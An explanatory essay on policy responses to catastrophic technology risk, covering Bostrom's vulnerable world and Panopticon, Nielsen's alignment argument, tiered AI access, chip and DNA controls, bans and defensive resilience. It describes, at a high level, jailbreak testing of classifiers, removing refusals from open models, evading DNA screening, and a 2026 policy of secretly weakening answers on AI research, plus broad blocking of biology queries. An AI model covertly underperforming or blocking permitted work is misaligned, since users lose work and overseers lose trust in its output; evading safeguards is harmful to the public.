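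The numbers also show why Bostrom thinks some cases need global governance as well as policing. Suppose monitoring were perfect everywhere except in one country of 10 million people, about the size of Portugal, that refused it. On the first set of assumptions, that country would produce 0.01 expected attacks a year and use up the whole allowance, even if no would-be attacker moved there. If one release of a germ could kill billions, Bostrom thinks a state that refused to monitor its citizens, perhaps because its constitution protected their privacy, would resemble a failed state that shelters pirates and terrorists, and other countries would have grounds for complaint. A country could therefore lose the choice to remain free of monitoring even if its citizens had voted for that.

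### The High-tech Panopticon

Bostrom's "High-tech Panopticon" is named after a prison designed by the English philosopher Jeremy Bentham, in which one guard could observe any inmate. In Bostrom's version, everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones pointing in all directions. The tag continuously uploads encrypted video and sound, and AI programs classify what the wearer is doing from hand movements, nearby objects and other clues. If something looks suspicious, the system sends the recording to a "patriot monitoring station", where a "freedom officer" watches and listens. The officer can speak to the wearer and ask for an explanation or a better view, or can send an inspector, a police unit or a drone. Bostrom chose the Orwellian names to remind readers how else a government might use the system.

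People would be allowed to take the tag off only in places with enough other sensors, which would include most buildings and vehicles. Software would blur intimate parts of the body, the system could hide faces and names until investigators needed them, and both AI and human supervisors would watch the officers. In one variant, the system would show an anonymous recording to 100 randomly chosen citizens and pass it to the authorities only if at least 10 of them thought it deserved investigation.

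Encryption would give no protection, because the tag would record what people typed and what appeared on their screens. It would also record someone using an open-weight AI model at home with no internet connection. The Panopticon could therefore find misuse that a model's developer would never see, but nobody could consult an AI in private.

Bostrom suggests that if monitoring one person for a year came to cost about $140, monitoring everyone would take less than 1% of world GDP. Whether this was true in 2019 depends on how GDP is measured, which he does not specify. Monitoring the roughly 7.7 billion people alive then would have cost about $1.08 trillion. That was 1.2% of world GDP at market exchange rates (about $88 trillion), but 0.8% at purchasing power parity (about $135 trillion), which adjusts for lower prices in poorer countries. World GDP at market rates has grown since then, and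 $140 a person would now be roughly 1% of it. Purchasing power parity is a reasonable measure for the wages of local officers, but less so for cameras and chips that governments would buy at world prices.

The $140 figure is a bigger problem, because it is a supposition about future prices and Bostrom doesn't break it down. An officer paid $14,000 a year, roughly the world's output per head, would use up the whole budget for 100 people and leave nothing for tags, data storage or drones. The system is affordable only if software does nearly all the watching. This has become more plausible since 2019. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) says that AI has dramatically reduced the money and labour that governments need for large-scale surveillance. Bostrom adds that at $140 the Panopticon would probably save money overall by nearly eliminating many kinds of crime and removing much of the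 cost of police, courts and prisons. But these savings depend on the system working as described.

A government could also act on much weaker evidence without monitoring everyone. Bostrom imagines a policy of locking up anyone who, according to unreliable indicators, has a greater than 1% chance of attempting to destroy a city. Among people close to that threshold, the state would imprison about 99 harmless people for every real plotter. He thinks the public would probably support this after losing a few great cities. A less severe version would require only people on a long list of suspects to wear the tags. That would be much less intrusive for everyone else, but it would miss any attacker the authorities had never noticed.

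### Building the system before anyone needs it

Bostrom objects to the compromise of watching everyone only once a black ball appears, because there might not be enough time to set up the surveillance. A reliable system would take many years to build, and longer to win political support, but the warning could be very short. A laboratory might publish a result in a scientific journal, and a week later a blogger might explain how anyone could use it to kill on a massive scale, leaving governments days or hours to respond.

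He also doubts that a visible danger is enough to make governments act. For decades both sides in the Cold War accepted that a nuclear war could destroy them, and getting rid of the weapons would have saved more than $10 trillion. They still managed only limited disarmament.

So Bostrom suggests that governments could in theory build the capacity for intrusive monitoring in advance and leave most of it unused. He accepts that a standby system would make oppression more likely, a danger he calls "turnkey totalitarianism". He suggests reducing this danger through structured transparency, so that several independent bodies would have to agree before the system could operate. He also argues that building the system carefully in calm times might prevent frightened officials from building a worse one in a crisis.

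The timing argument is strong against building a surveillance system from nothing after a warning. It is weaker as an argument for a standby system, because somebody still has to recognise the danger and switch the system on. If the first sign of a black ball is a germ already spreading, a standby system would also be too late. It would help most where the warning comes before the first attack, or where the world can survive the first few attacks, as with easy nukes. In the worst biological case, only a system that was already running would be in time, and people would have to live under it without knowing whether the danger existed.

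Bostrom concludes that the hypothesis gives governments a reason to favour stronger monitoring and global governance, but he leaves open whether the reasons against are stronger and does not recommend building the Panopticon. His paper mentions several reasons against, including the help that monitoring would give to despots and the loss of anonymity for people with unpopular beliefs, but does not try to weigh them. He says in *Mass surveillance could save us from extinction, claims Professor*, an article in the Oxford student newspaper Cherwell, that the paper "doesn't exactly argue for mass surveillance". Some readers have taken it as a recommendation anyway. That is partly Bostrom's fault, since he writes in the summary of policy implications at the front that civilization "would need" worldwide real-time surveillance to have a general capacity to deal with inventions that let individuals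 kill on a massive scale. A reader can accept this claim about what that capacity requires and still think the surveillance would do too much harm to be justified.

Bostrom says the strength of his reason for monitoring is roughly proportional to the probability that the hypothesis is true. Someone who thinks it 5% likely therefore has about a tenth as much reason to support monitoring as someone who thinks it 50% likely. But people who wore the tags would lose just as much privacy if the hypothesis were false.

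### Whether the world is vulnerable

Very few people want to destroy civilization, and those who do may be bad at it. Many terrorists use violence to get something, such as territory or the release of prisoners, and a government can sometimes bargain with them. That leaves people who want destruction for its own sake, who are rarer and probably find it harder to recruit skilled helpers. People can already do terrible things, but hardly anyone does. Either these acts are harder than they look, or the people who want to commit them are less competent than we fear, or existing police work is better than we think. Any of these explanations would lower the numbers in the arithmetic above.

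The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo is the standard counterexample. According to Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, it had more than 10,000 recruits by the mid-1990s, some with real scientific expertise, and its leaders moved from predicting the apocalypse to trying to cause it. Police found enough of the nerve agent sarin to kill over four million people. The cult's attacks killed dozens. Aum shows that the apocalyptic residual exists and can include educated people. It also gives the sceptic some support, because a large, determined and well-funded group fell far short of its aim. But a black ball would be dangerous because attackers would no longer need much competence, so past failures are only weak evidence of how they would do with one.

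Bostrom's urn suggests that people draw inventions blindly, although he later allows that they may get clues about a ball before drawing it. Ćirković objects in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect* that researchers could map dangerous technologies in advance. How dangerous an invention is also depends on what has already been invented. A germ that would devastate a world without good vaccines might be manageable in a world that could make one in a week. If every black ball has a countermeasure that people could also invent, faster progress might make the world safer by shortening the time between the two.

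Suppose an antidote would normally arrive ten years after the weapon. If all research went twice as fast, the dangerous period would shrink to five years. But an antidote such as a vaccine protects no one until it has been manufactured and people have taken it, and those steps might not speed up as much. An attacker may also need to succeed only once, in one place, while the defence has to be ready nearly everywhere. Bostrom agrees that a vulnerability ends once an affordable defence exists, and the objection shows that monitoring may be unnecessary for many dangerous technologies, but it doesn't show that the defence will arrive in time.

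Nielsen proposes the Friendly World Hypothesis, which is roughly the opposite of Bostrom's view. Under this hypothesis, people are extremely unlikely ever to gain capabilities that make the end of civilization nearly inevitable, even if policing and global governance stay as limited as they are now. He thinks most people who work on technology assume something like this without having argued for it, as he did for most of his life. He regards the two hypotheses as positions on a continuum. Taken literally, both could be true, because Nielsen's is about civilization ending and Bostrom's is about it being devastated. A technology that would very likely kill 20% of humanity but leave civilization able to recover would be consistent with both.

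Nielsen thinks the question depends on whether "recipes for ruin" exist, meaning simple, cheap and nearly ungovernable methods for causing immense destruction. Experiments cannot settle this in the usual way, because it concerns every technology that people might ever develop. Somebody could prove that a recipe exists by inventing one, but Nielsen thinks scientists should resist trying.

Nielsen argues that chance has produced only a tiny fraction of the possible arrangements of matter, whereas someone who understands the science can search for dangerous ones directly. This answers a possible objection from believers in a friendly world, that if a simple arrangement of ordinary matter could destroy the planet, it would have come about by accident in the last few billion years. The nuclear bomb is an example of a dangerous arrangement found through science. Admiral William Leahy, the top American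 military officer at the end of the Second World War, had taught physics and chemistry, yet he predicted, as "an expert in explosives", that it would never go off.

Nielsen also imagines a planet with a carbon dioxide atmosphere and widespread magnesium sands, each grain covered in a thin protective layer. Its inhabitants would never have seen a fire, since carbon dioxide normally puts fires out. But burning magnesium is hot enough to break carbon dioxide apart and release oxygen. Once the inhabitants had learned enough chemistry, one of them could use a little oxygen and a spark to start a fire that spread across the sands. Nielsen has made only a few basic checks of the chemistry, but the example illustrates how people could live in a vulnerable world for a very long time without any sign of it.

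Examples like these are good reasons not to be confident that the world is friendly, but they don't establish how likely it is to be vulnerable. Nielsen's best real example is ordinary fire, which he calls a sort of prototype recipe for ruin. One person can start a fire for free and cause millions or even billions of dollars of damage. He cites an estimate that fire cost the United States about 1.9% of GDP in 2014, with $273 billion spent on protection and $55 billion in losses. Fire supports his point that easy acts can do enormous harm, but it also counts against moving straight from easy destruction to mass monitoring, because Americans manage it with building codes, sprinklers and fire brigades, without monitoring everyone who could start one. Nielsen worries about a recipe a few orders of magnitude more damaging, for which there might be no equivalent of the sprinkler.

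### When AI does what its user wants

Much research on AI safety tries to make AI systems do what people intend, which researchers call alignment. Nielsen's 2025 essay argues that success at this could still increase the danger. He is writing about artificial superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at almost any intellectual task and can also act in the physical world. His argument has four steps:

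1. A deep understanding of nature can be used for both good and harm. Quantum mechanics led to modern medicine and electronics, and also to nuclear weapons.
2. A superintelligent system would speed up discovery, and might find a recipe for ruin that people would otherwise have taken centuries to find, or never found at all. It would also give a user without training the help of something like a team of brilliant scientists.
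3. Alignment makes AI more useful and acceptable to customers and governments, so it brings more money into the field and speeds up the development of more powerful systems.
4. Developers can train their own products to refuse dangerous requests, but armies, criminals and others can use the same techniques to build or modify systems that obey them instead.

For the third step, Nielsen points to reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method that trains a model to give answers people approve of. Researchers concerned about safety developed it, and it made ChatGPT polite enough to become very popular, which helped start the current race. For the fourth, he cites work by the biologist Kevin Esvelt and colleagues, who retrained an open model for only a few hundred dollars and made it far more helpful to somebody seeking a pandemic virus.

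In the arithmetic above, AI of this kind might raise each willing person's chance of success without changing the number of willing people. If that chance rose from one in a thousand to one in a hundred, the expected number of attacks would rise from 8 to 80 a year, and monitoring could miss only one in 8,000. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) adds that mutual assured destruction, which deters states from attacking one another, would not work once terrorists had advanced AI, so society would have to defend against each weapon separately. It suggests that surveillance might help but leaves open under what conditions.

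Nielsen calls alignment, or having AI do what people want, a subsidiary goal that is probably necessary for safety but far from sufficient. He fears that many people working on it at OpenAI and Anthropic have made a catastrophe more likely. That fear depends on the third step, which is the hardest to establish. Companies had strong commercial reasons to make their models cooperative anyway, so safety researchers may have made powerful AI arrive only slightly sooner. A model that reliably refuses to help with a virus also prevents some attacks as long as attackers have nothing better to use. The second and fourth steps are more secure, and they are enough to show that an obedient AI can be dangerous in the wrong hands.

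Nielsen thinks the best reply is that institutions will adapt, as they usually have. They can control the equipment that makes DNA and screen orders for dangerous sequences, and they will have AI to help. Someone in 5000 BCE might have expected general ruin on hearing that individuals would one day have a thousand times as much destructive power, yet people developed the rule of law and democracy. Nielsen accepts that this approach will work well in the short term, but he doubts that institutions can keep up if abilities jump suddenly.

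Nielsen takes the vulnerable world seriously but is extremely reluctant to accept the Panopticon, and he suspects there are other ways out. He has sketched one idea, "provably beneficial surveillance", which would detect catastrophic threats while guaranteeing liberties at least as good as those people have today. He thinks it might succeed where safe AI would not, because making one's own AI safe doesn't stop a bad actor from building an unsafe one, while a monitoring system could watch for threats from both. He hasn't designed such a system, but he is encouraged that obvious improvements to surveillance remain untried. Existing agencies have had little outside oversight or competition and have rarely shared the work among bodies with different motives.

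## The case for controlling developers and access instead of the public

Governments keep dangerous medicines out of the wrong hands mainly by licensing manufacturers and pharmacies, not by searching people's homes. People who favor controlling developers and access want to treat powerful AI in much the same way. They would leave the public alone as far as possible and supervise the companies that train the most capable models, the makers of the chips needed for training, and the suppliers of synthetic DNA, which an attacker might need to turn a model's advice into a virus.

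The plan depends on there being few companies to supervise. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes a chip industry that relies on TSMC for manufacturing, Nvidia for design, and ASML and a few others for chipmaking machines. Fewer than one in 400,000 chips produced in 2023 was a high-end AI chip for data centres, so a rule about those chips need not affect phones, cars or home computers. Only a handful of developers train the most capable models, and each spends hundreds of millions of dollars or more. O'Gara and colleagues think regulating these developers is both easier and better than regulating the many startups and academics who also use AI hardware.

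Supervising companies also exposes less of people's private lives than monitoring the public does. An inspector in a data centre may learn trade secrets, while an official who can look into every home learns who is ill and who has lost their faith. But the public still loses some freedom, because supervised companies pass their restrictions on to their customers.

### What restricted access could gain

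The invented numbers from the argument for monitoring show how large the gain could be. With one willing person in a million and a one-in-a-thousand chance of success, they gave 8 expected attacks a year when all 8 billion people had the necessary ability. If a developer gives it to one million vetted users, and nobody else can get it, the number is:

1,000,000 × 0.000001 × 0.001 = 0.001 a year

That is one attack every thousand years on average, without any cameras in people's homes. The whole improvement comes from having fewer users, because the calculation assumes that vetted users are just as dangerous as everybody else.

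They might be more dangerous, because attackers have a special reason to apply. Other assumptions could fail too, as the table shows.

| Who has the ability | Expected attacks a year | Chance of at least one a year |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 8 | 99.97% |
| One million users who are no more dangerous than average | 0.001 | 0.1% |
| Vetted users, after all 8,000 willing people apply and 1% of them get through | 0.08 | 8% |
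| One million experts, with a one-in-ten chance of success for any who are willing | 0.1 | 10% |
| One million users, but willing outsiders still have a one-in-10,000 chance | 0.8 | 55% |

If all 8,000 willing people apply, the developer can admit at most 10 of them and still keep the yearly chance of an attack to about 1%. It would have to reject all but one in 800, the same proportion of attacks that universal monitoring would have to stop. Against determined attackers, vetting therefore has to be as accurate as monitoring, but it burdens only the applicants.

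Vetting can confirm that an applicant is a biologist at a university, but not what the biologist intends. The FBI concluded that a scientist at a US Army biodefence laboratory sent the anthrax letters that killed five people in 2001. Someone like that would pass almost any professional check and would be more likely to succeed at an attack than an average member of the public.

The last row may be the most important. Outsiders might get around the safeguards on the public version, steal a vetted user's password or steal the model itself. Anthropic judges in its *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5 that a highly sophisticated state that made a determined attempt could have a significant chance of getting the model's biological abilities without the safeguards. Outsiders might also wait until somebody publishes a similar model.

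### Controls on models, customers, DNA and chips

Under tiered access, the public gets a restricted version of a model and vetted users get a less restricted one. Developers often enforce the restriction with classifiers, smaller AI systems that look for forbidden subjects in requests and answers and can stop the main model from responding. Developers check customers to decide who gets which version. Companies that rent out thousands of chips could make similar checks, as banks do before opening an account, to find out who is training a large model.

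A laboratory that wants a piece of DNA usually sends the sequence to a company that makes it. The company can use software to compare the sequence with those of dangerous viruses and toxins, and if there is a match, it can ask who the customer is and why they need the DNA. Few people order DNA, and most of those who do work for an institution that can vouch for them, so these checks restrict individual freedom only slightly.

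Screening also works whichever AI model the attacker consulted, even one run offline at home. But an attacker might split an order among several suppliers, find one that doesn't screen, or alter the sequence so the software misses it. Anthropic tests whether its models can design DNA fragments that would get past screening. Cyberattacks have no equivalent safeguard, because the attacker doesn't have to order any physical material.

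Developers can also remove dangerous material before training so that the model never learns it. The Chinese company Moonshot removed cyberattack material from the training data for Kimi K3.1 Pro, as The Next Web reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (October 2026). This reduced the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, compared with 33% for its predecessor.

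Moonshot gave up 9.5 points of a possible 57.5-point improvement, or about a sixth. The model failed twice as many of the tasks as it otherwise would have, but it was still far better at hacking than the previous version, probably because hacking depends largely on ordinary programming skill, which Moonshot had good reason to keep. A security engineer testing an employer's network loses the use of the same abilities as a criminal does. The benefit is that the gap in the model's knowledge remains after people download it. Somebody with a copy can cheaply train it to stop refusing requests, but to restore the missing abilities they would have to find the missing material and train the model on it.

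Chips offer a way to control who can train a powerful model at all. O'Gara and colleagues discuss several mechanisms that manufacturers could build into them:

- Location verification would show where a chip is. One method is to time its reply to a signal from a trusted server. If the reply takes 10 milliseconds, the chip can't be more than 1,500 kilometres away, because nothing travels faster than light. A chip smuggled from Singapore to Beijing could not answer a server in Singapore that quickly.
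- Offline licensing would make a chip work only while it held a valid cryptographic licence. An owner who broke the rules could fail to get the next one.
- Limits on connections would stop owners from linking more than a certain number of chips into one large cluster, which training the most capable models requires.

O'Gara and colleagues present these as subjects for research, and many problems remain unsolved. The chip's owner may be a state with excellent engineers, so the mechanism has to withstand physical tampering. Changes to chips also take a long time to reach production. A careless design could let governments spy on legitimate work, although a good one might reduce other restrictions. For instance, if a seller could prove where its chips were, the United States would have less reason to block sales to whole countries to prevent smuggling.

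These mechanisms are better suited to preventing the creation of a dangerous model than to preventing its misuse. Once somebody has published a model, people can run it on far fewer chips than its developer needed to train it.

### Claude Mythos and Fable in 2026

Anthropic's releases in 2026 are the most detailed example of tiered access so far. In April the company gave Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusually strong hacking abilities, only to selected defenders and providers of critical software, through a programme called Project Glasswing. *Anthropic widens Project Glasswing reach* (Davison, 2026) reports that about 50 initial partners searched their own code for vulnerabilities and had found more than 10,000 by early June. Anthropic said at the start that it hoped to offer everyone a model of this class once it had safeguards that could reliably prevent misuse.

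It did so on June 9. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) noted that less than three months earlier the company had thought no existing safeguards were sufficient. The public version, Claude Fable 5, had classifiers for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, AI development, and distillation (training a rival model on another model's answers). When a classifier detected one of these subjects, an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, usually answered instead. The version for Glasswing partners, Claude Mythos 5, was the same model without the cybersecurity restrictions.

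Anthropic reported that more than 95% of Fable sessions never switched to the weaker model. Outside testers spent over 1,000 hours in a bug bounty without finding a universal jailbreak, a technique that unlocks a whole class of forbidden behaviour. However, the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a short test. Most users therefore lost little, and attackers faced a serious obstacle, but some professions lost more than the average over all sessions suggests.

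Biologists lost the most when Anthropic launched Fable 5. The company blocked almost all biology queries because developing narrower safeguards would have taken weeks or months longer. It gave examples of how hard it is to separate good research from bad. Scientists developed captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, from toxic components of snake venom, and making a live vaccine means growing the germ it protects against. In August Anthropic reduced biology-related switches by about 85%, mostly by allowing everyday questions about health and education, but virology, toxicology and molecular design remained blocked. According to Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists*, biology and chemistry researchers were still limited to Opus models, although the company had enrolled the first participants in an access programme it was developing with the US government.

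For about two and a half weeks in June, the public couldn't use Fable 5. Amazon researchers had found a way to make it identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code demonstrating how to exploit one. On June 12, the US government responded with export controls that barred foreign nationals, wherever they were, from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't reliably verify nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone and didn't restore Fable 5 until July 1. Anthropic later found that every model it tested, including its small Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration.

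Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the problem, but if its tests were right, the government had cut off every user over something that much weaker models could do. The suspension also complicates the claim that supervising a few firms places little burden on the public. A single order to Anthropic took the model away from all its customers, including those the government did not want to restrict. If Anthropic had known its users' nationalities, American users could have kept their access, but they would have had to give up some privacy.

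Anthropic relaxed its restrictions further in the autumn. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* says that the September version could find vulnerabilities, though not write exploits for them, and that the cybersecurity safeguards would intervene about 60% less often for users of Anthropic's coding tool. Mythos 5.1 was available only to a set of vetted US organisations. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 9, 2026) again describes one model with two levels of safeguards. By then, organisations in cybersecurity or biomedical research could apply for Mythos through expanded verification programmes.

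Seven months after the first restricted release, the public had access to most of what a better model could do, and the company had narrowed several restrictions that had proved too broad. This counts in favour of tiered access, since a law or a worldwide surveillance system would be much harder to adjust. But these changes depended almost entirely on the company's willingness to make them, and a biologist outside the programme still couldn't use Fable for professional research.

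Restricting access does not spare ordinary users from monitoring altogether. Software checks every request, and Anthropic began keeping all conversations with models of this class for 30 days, including those of business customers, to look for complex attacks. It promised not to train models on the data and to log all human access to it. It also planned to let large customers store the data on their own systems and do any human review themselves, with the change introduced in stages from the autumn. This monitoring is much less intrusive than cameras in the home, and people can avoid it by using another product.

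### What users were told when a request was restricted

Anthropic told users about most restrictions as they happened. *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* explains that a notice appears when the model switches, and that a label shows which model wrote the answer. Users can turn off automatic switching. The conversation then pauses instead, and they can edit the message or send it to a weaker model themselves. Developers who connect their own software to Claude get a refusal with a stated reason, and must set up any switch to another model themselves.

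The classifiers also check files, web pages and anything else the model reads, so a user can trigger a block without typing anything suspicious. Users who think a block was mistaken can send feedback, which Anthropic uses to improve the safeguards. They may still be charged, because Anthropic bills for some requests, including biology requests, that it blocks before the model writes anything. It does this to discourage coordinated attempts to defeat the safeguards.

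At launch, Anthropic made an exception for requests about developing advanced language models. Fable 5 would respond to these less effectively without telling the user. Anthropic disclosed this in the original system card, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. It expected the policy to affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organisations. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) describes a "huge outcry". Within two days of the launch, Anthropic apologised and said it would make these restrictions visible too. Willison welcomed the change but would have preferred the company to stop restricting AI research altogether.

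Anthropic had a practical reason for the secrecy. Attackers can probe a visible safeguard until they find a way around it, so it has to be harder to bypass. The company said a hidden one could be narrower and block fewer honest people by mistake. But a researcher who gets a deliberately weakened answer may blame the idea being tested and abandon it even if it is good, whereas a researcher who is openly refused can look for help elsewhere. For someone who cares about autonomy, a few secret restrictions may therefore be worse than many visible ones.

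This restriction was also less directly aimed at preventing misuse. Anthropic explains in its system card that it worried about speeding up other developers who might build equally dangerous systems without adequate safeguards. That is a real risk, but the restriction also made it harder for competitors to use Claude to compete with Anthropic. A heading in the system card calls the original measures "competitive use safeguards". When a company's safety argument also serves its commercial interest, outsiders have good reason to want someone else to check the argument.

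### Open-weight models arrive months later

The most serious objection to controlling access is that the control doesn't last. If a company in another country publishes a model with similar abilities, anyone can download it, remove its refusals and use it without being vetted. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), Sebastian Raschka calculated from benchmark scores that the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models available to the public, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, about six months. In cybersecurity, the research group Epoch AI put the gap at six to seven months in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026).

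If Epoch AI's gap applied to Claude Mythos Preview, the abilities Anthropic restricted in April would have been available to download by about October or November. The averages can be misleading, because an open model may catch up faster at general coding than at some rare and dangerous skill. Raschka also compared open models only with publicly available ones, so the gap with models that companies restrict or keep to themselves is probably longer. Even so, both figures are in months, so the table's favourable row, in which nobody outside the vetted million has the ability, would soon stop applying.

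As open models improve, a restriction can also end up mainly affecting people who obey it. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* says that in November the public version still sent flagged cybersecurity requests to Opus 4.8, a model the company already had in June. If an honest engineer or a criminal could by then get equally good help from a downloaded model, as they might, the block on Fable would protect very little.

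Supporters of access controls reply that a delay is useful. Glasswing's partners could look for flaws in their own software before most attackers had a comparable tool. Since each new generation of models brings another delay, defenders could always have abilities that most attackers won't have for another six months. For widely used software maintained by a large staff, six months is often enough to fix a flaw and distribute the fix. The delay is much less useful to a hospital that relies on an old machine nobody updates. Finding the 10,000 flaws also protects no one until somebody has fixed them and users have installed the fixes.

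A delay is worth less against catastrophic attacks. With the invented numbers, holding back a dangerous ability for six months prevents four expected attacks, but then attacks continue at eight a year. If civilization can't survive even one attack, the delay only helps if people use it to build a defence or find a control that still works after the model is public. DNA screening might be such a control, at least for attackers who have to order the DNA.

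Developers can also try to lengthen the delay. Anthropic does this with classifiers that detect distillation, and with Fable 5.1 it closed off a common way of extracting the model's reasoning. Chip controls could slow rivals' training. But no developer can stop a determined competitor from making the same discoveries independently. The delay would shrink if open-weight companies caught up and grow if they stopped publishing their best models.

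### Banning the technology

If restricting access to a dangerous model only delays misuse, a government could forbid companies to build it. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, goes furthest in this direction. The bill, which has not become law, would outlaw superintelligent AI and any system with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development, and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence.

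A ban has one advantage over tiered access. If no company has built a superintelligent model, no thief can steal it and no vetted user can use it in an attack. A ban also answers Nielsen's worry that an obedient superintelligence would be dangerous in the wrong hands. But everybody would lose any good the technology would have done, including the doctors and security engineers whom a vetting programme would have admitted.

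The libertarian magazine Reason criticised the bill in *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI...* (November 2026), objecting, as the title indicates, that it would cover systems that already exist. If that is right, people would lose tools they now use for work and study, and the bill's supporters would need evidence that those tools are dangerous, not just that a future system might be. More careful drafting would not easily solve this problem. A ban on only finished superintelligence might come too late to stop anyone from building it, while a ban on its precursors has to name traits that useful and fairly safe systems may share.

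An American ban would not bind Moonshot or any other foreign developer either. If other countries continued, Americans might give up the benefits and still face the attacks. A worldwide ban would avoid this, but governments would need a way to check one another's data centres. The chip mechanisms that researchers have yet to perfect are partly meant for this. In November Casar named a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, as a priority for the next Congress. It would probably leave most existing tools alone and so do nothing about the harm people can already do with them.

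## The case for stronger defences instead of restrictions

Society could try to make attacks fail instead of restricting AI. If a hospital has repaired the flaw that a ransomware gang relies on, the attack fails regardless of which model the gang used or whether its members passed an identity check. The repair also stops attackers who use no AI or who downloaded a foreign model that no domestic law can reach. Security engineers keep all their tools, and nobody has to read anyone's conversations. Most of the cost falls on taxpayers and the owners of vulnerable systems.

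### Resilience instead of nonproliferation

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the best-known case for this approach in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to transform society over decades, as electricity and the internet did, with people and organisations mostly in control. They want governments to meet catastrophic risks with resilience, which means preparing society to absorb damage and recover from it. They oppose nonproliferation, the policy of keeping powerful AI in a few hands, as governments try to do with nuclear weapons.

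Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that anyone could enforce nonproliferation for long. Many people know how to train models and the cost keeps falling, so an authority would need stricter controls every year just to keep the same abilities from the same people. If the controls worked, the world would depend on a handful of models, and a flaw in one of them could affect a large part of the economy at once. Fewer people would also have capable AI to defend themselves with.

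Narayanan and Kapoor add that other companies are often better placed than a model's developer to recognise misuse. If a fraudster uses a model to write a persuasive email that appears to come from a bank, the email provider can see that a new account has sent it, with a link to an unfamiliar website, to 10,000 strangers. They would therefore put most of the effort into email filters, browsers and banks' fraud checks.

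Narayanan and Kapoor's argument depends heavily on having time. They think organisations adopt new technology slowly, which is a good reason to doubt that AI will quickly transform hospitals or power companies. But hospitals may be just as slow to adopt new defences. A criminal can start using a new model the day it comes out, while a hospital may need a budget, a supplier and a quiet period to update its machines. Narayanan and Kapoor also say they describe the median outcome and haven't tried to estimate probabilities. That is reasonable for predicting the economy, but a policy on catastrophes has to deal with outcomes far from the median.

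They have since clarified one limit of their view. In a November 2025 essay written with the forecasters behind *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI advances extremely fast, they agreed that AI able to do nearly all human intellectual work would not be a normal technology if it arrived soon, though they still thought this unlikely.

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, is more worried about AI and also distrusts central control. In *My techno-optimism* (2023) he proposed "defensive acceleration", or d/acc, which means deliberately speeding up technologies that make defence easier, such as vaccines and secure software, and preferring those that work without a central authority. He argues, partly on political grounds, that when attack is easy, people need a powerful protector, who may then oppress them. Mountains made Switzerland hard to conquer and helped the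 Swiss govern themselves, and Buterin hopes that better technology could give everyone some of that advantage.

In *d/acc: one year later* (January 2025), Buterin accepted that defences might not be ready if very powerful AI came soon. He suggested first making people legally liable for harm from AI. If that proved inadequate, he would consider an emergency brake that cut the world's available computing power by 90% to 99% for a year or two. To make this possible, large AI chips would need new signatures every week from three international bodies, and the signatures would work for every chip or for none. The brake would be a drastic restriction, but officials could not use it to target a single company or country. Someone who cares about non-domination might prefer it to a licence that an official can withhold from a particular person.

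### An example from biology

Defences against an epidemic work best together. Invented numbers can illustrate what each one contributes. Suppose each infected person infects three others, and each round of infections takes five days.

The first step is to detect an outbreak. Laboratories can sequence the genetic material in a city's sewage and look for anything multiplying quickly, even a germ no doctor has seen before. Each sample mixes waste from thousands of people, so it shows that an infection is spreading without identifying who has it.

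Cleaner indoor air slows the spread of airborne disease. In a standard model of airborne infection, a person's risk is 1 − e⁻ᵈ, where *d* is the dose they breathe in, and the dose is inversely proportional to how often clean air replaces the air in the room. If a room gets two changes of air an hour and filters add the equivalent of ten more, the dose falls to a sixth. Each person's risk of infection at a meeting would then fall from, for example, 50% to about 11%. Filters work without anyone having to identify the germ, so they would work against one that nobody had predicted, although they help less when people talk face to face.

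If half of all infections happen in rooms with such filters, and the filters prevent five-sixths of those, each person infects:

3 × (½ + ½ × ⅙) = 1.75 others

The epidemic still grows, but far more slowly, as the table shows for an outbreak that starts with one person.

| Days after the first case | New infections per round without filters | New infections per round with filters |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 59,000 | 270 |
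| 100 | 3.5 billion | 73,000 |
| 150 | The germ has run out of people | 20 million |

A vaccine could then end the epidemic. International vaccine funders have set a target of developing one within 100 days of identifying a new germ. A vaccine that met this target would arrive when each round was infecting 73,000 people if laboratories had detected the germ on the first day, or 20 million if detection had taken 50 days. The first covid vaccines took about eleven months, and at that speed even the slower epidemic would have infected most of the world before a vaccine arrived.

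These measures would require very little of ordinary people, and they would also reduce flu and colds. The $140 a year per person that Bostrom imagined for universal monitoring is roughly the price of a portable air purifier. But a germ designed by an attacker may be harder to stop than a natural one. Nielsen (2024) recalls in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* that scientists accidentally made mousepox much more lethal, and that later work produced a version that killed even vaccinated mice.

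### Finding software flaws first

In software, a defender finds a flaw, proves it is real and tells the program's developers privately. They write a fix, which they may give to the largest users before publishing it. Once the fix is public, users need to update quickly, because attackers can compare the old and new code to find the flaw and then attack anyone who hasn't updated.

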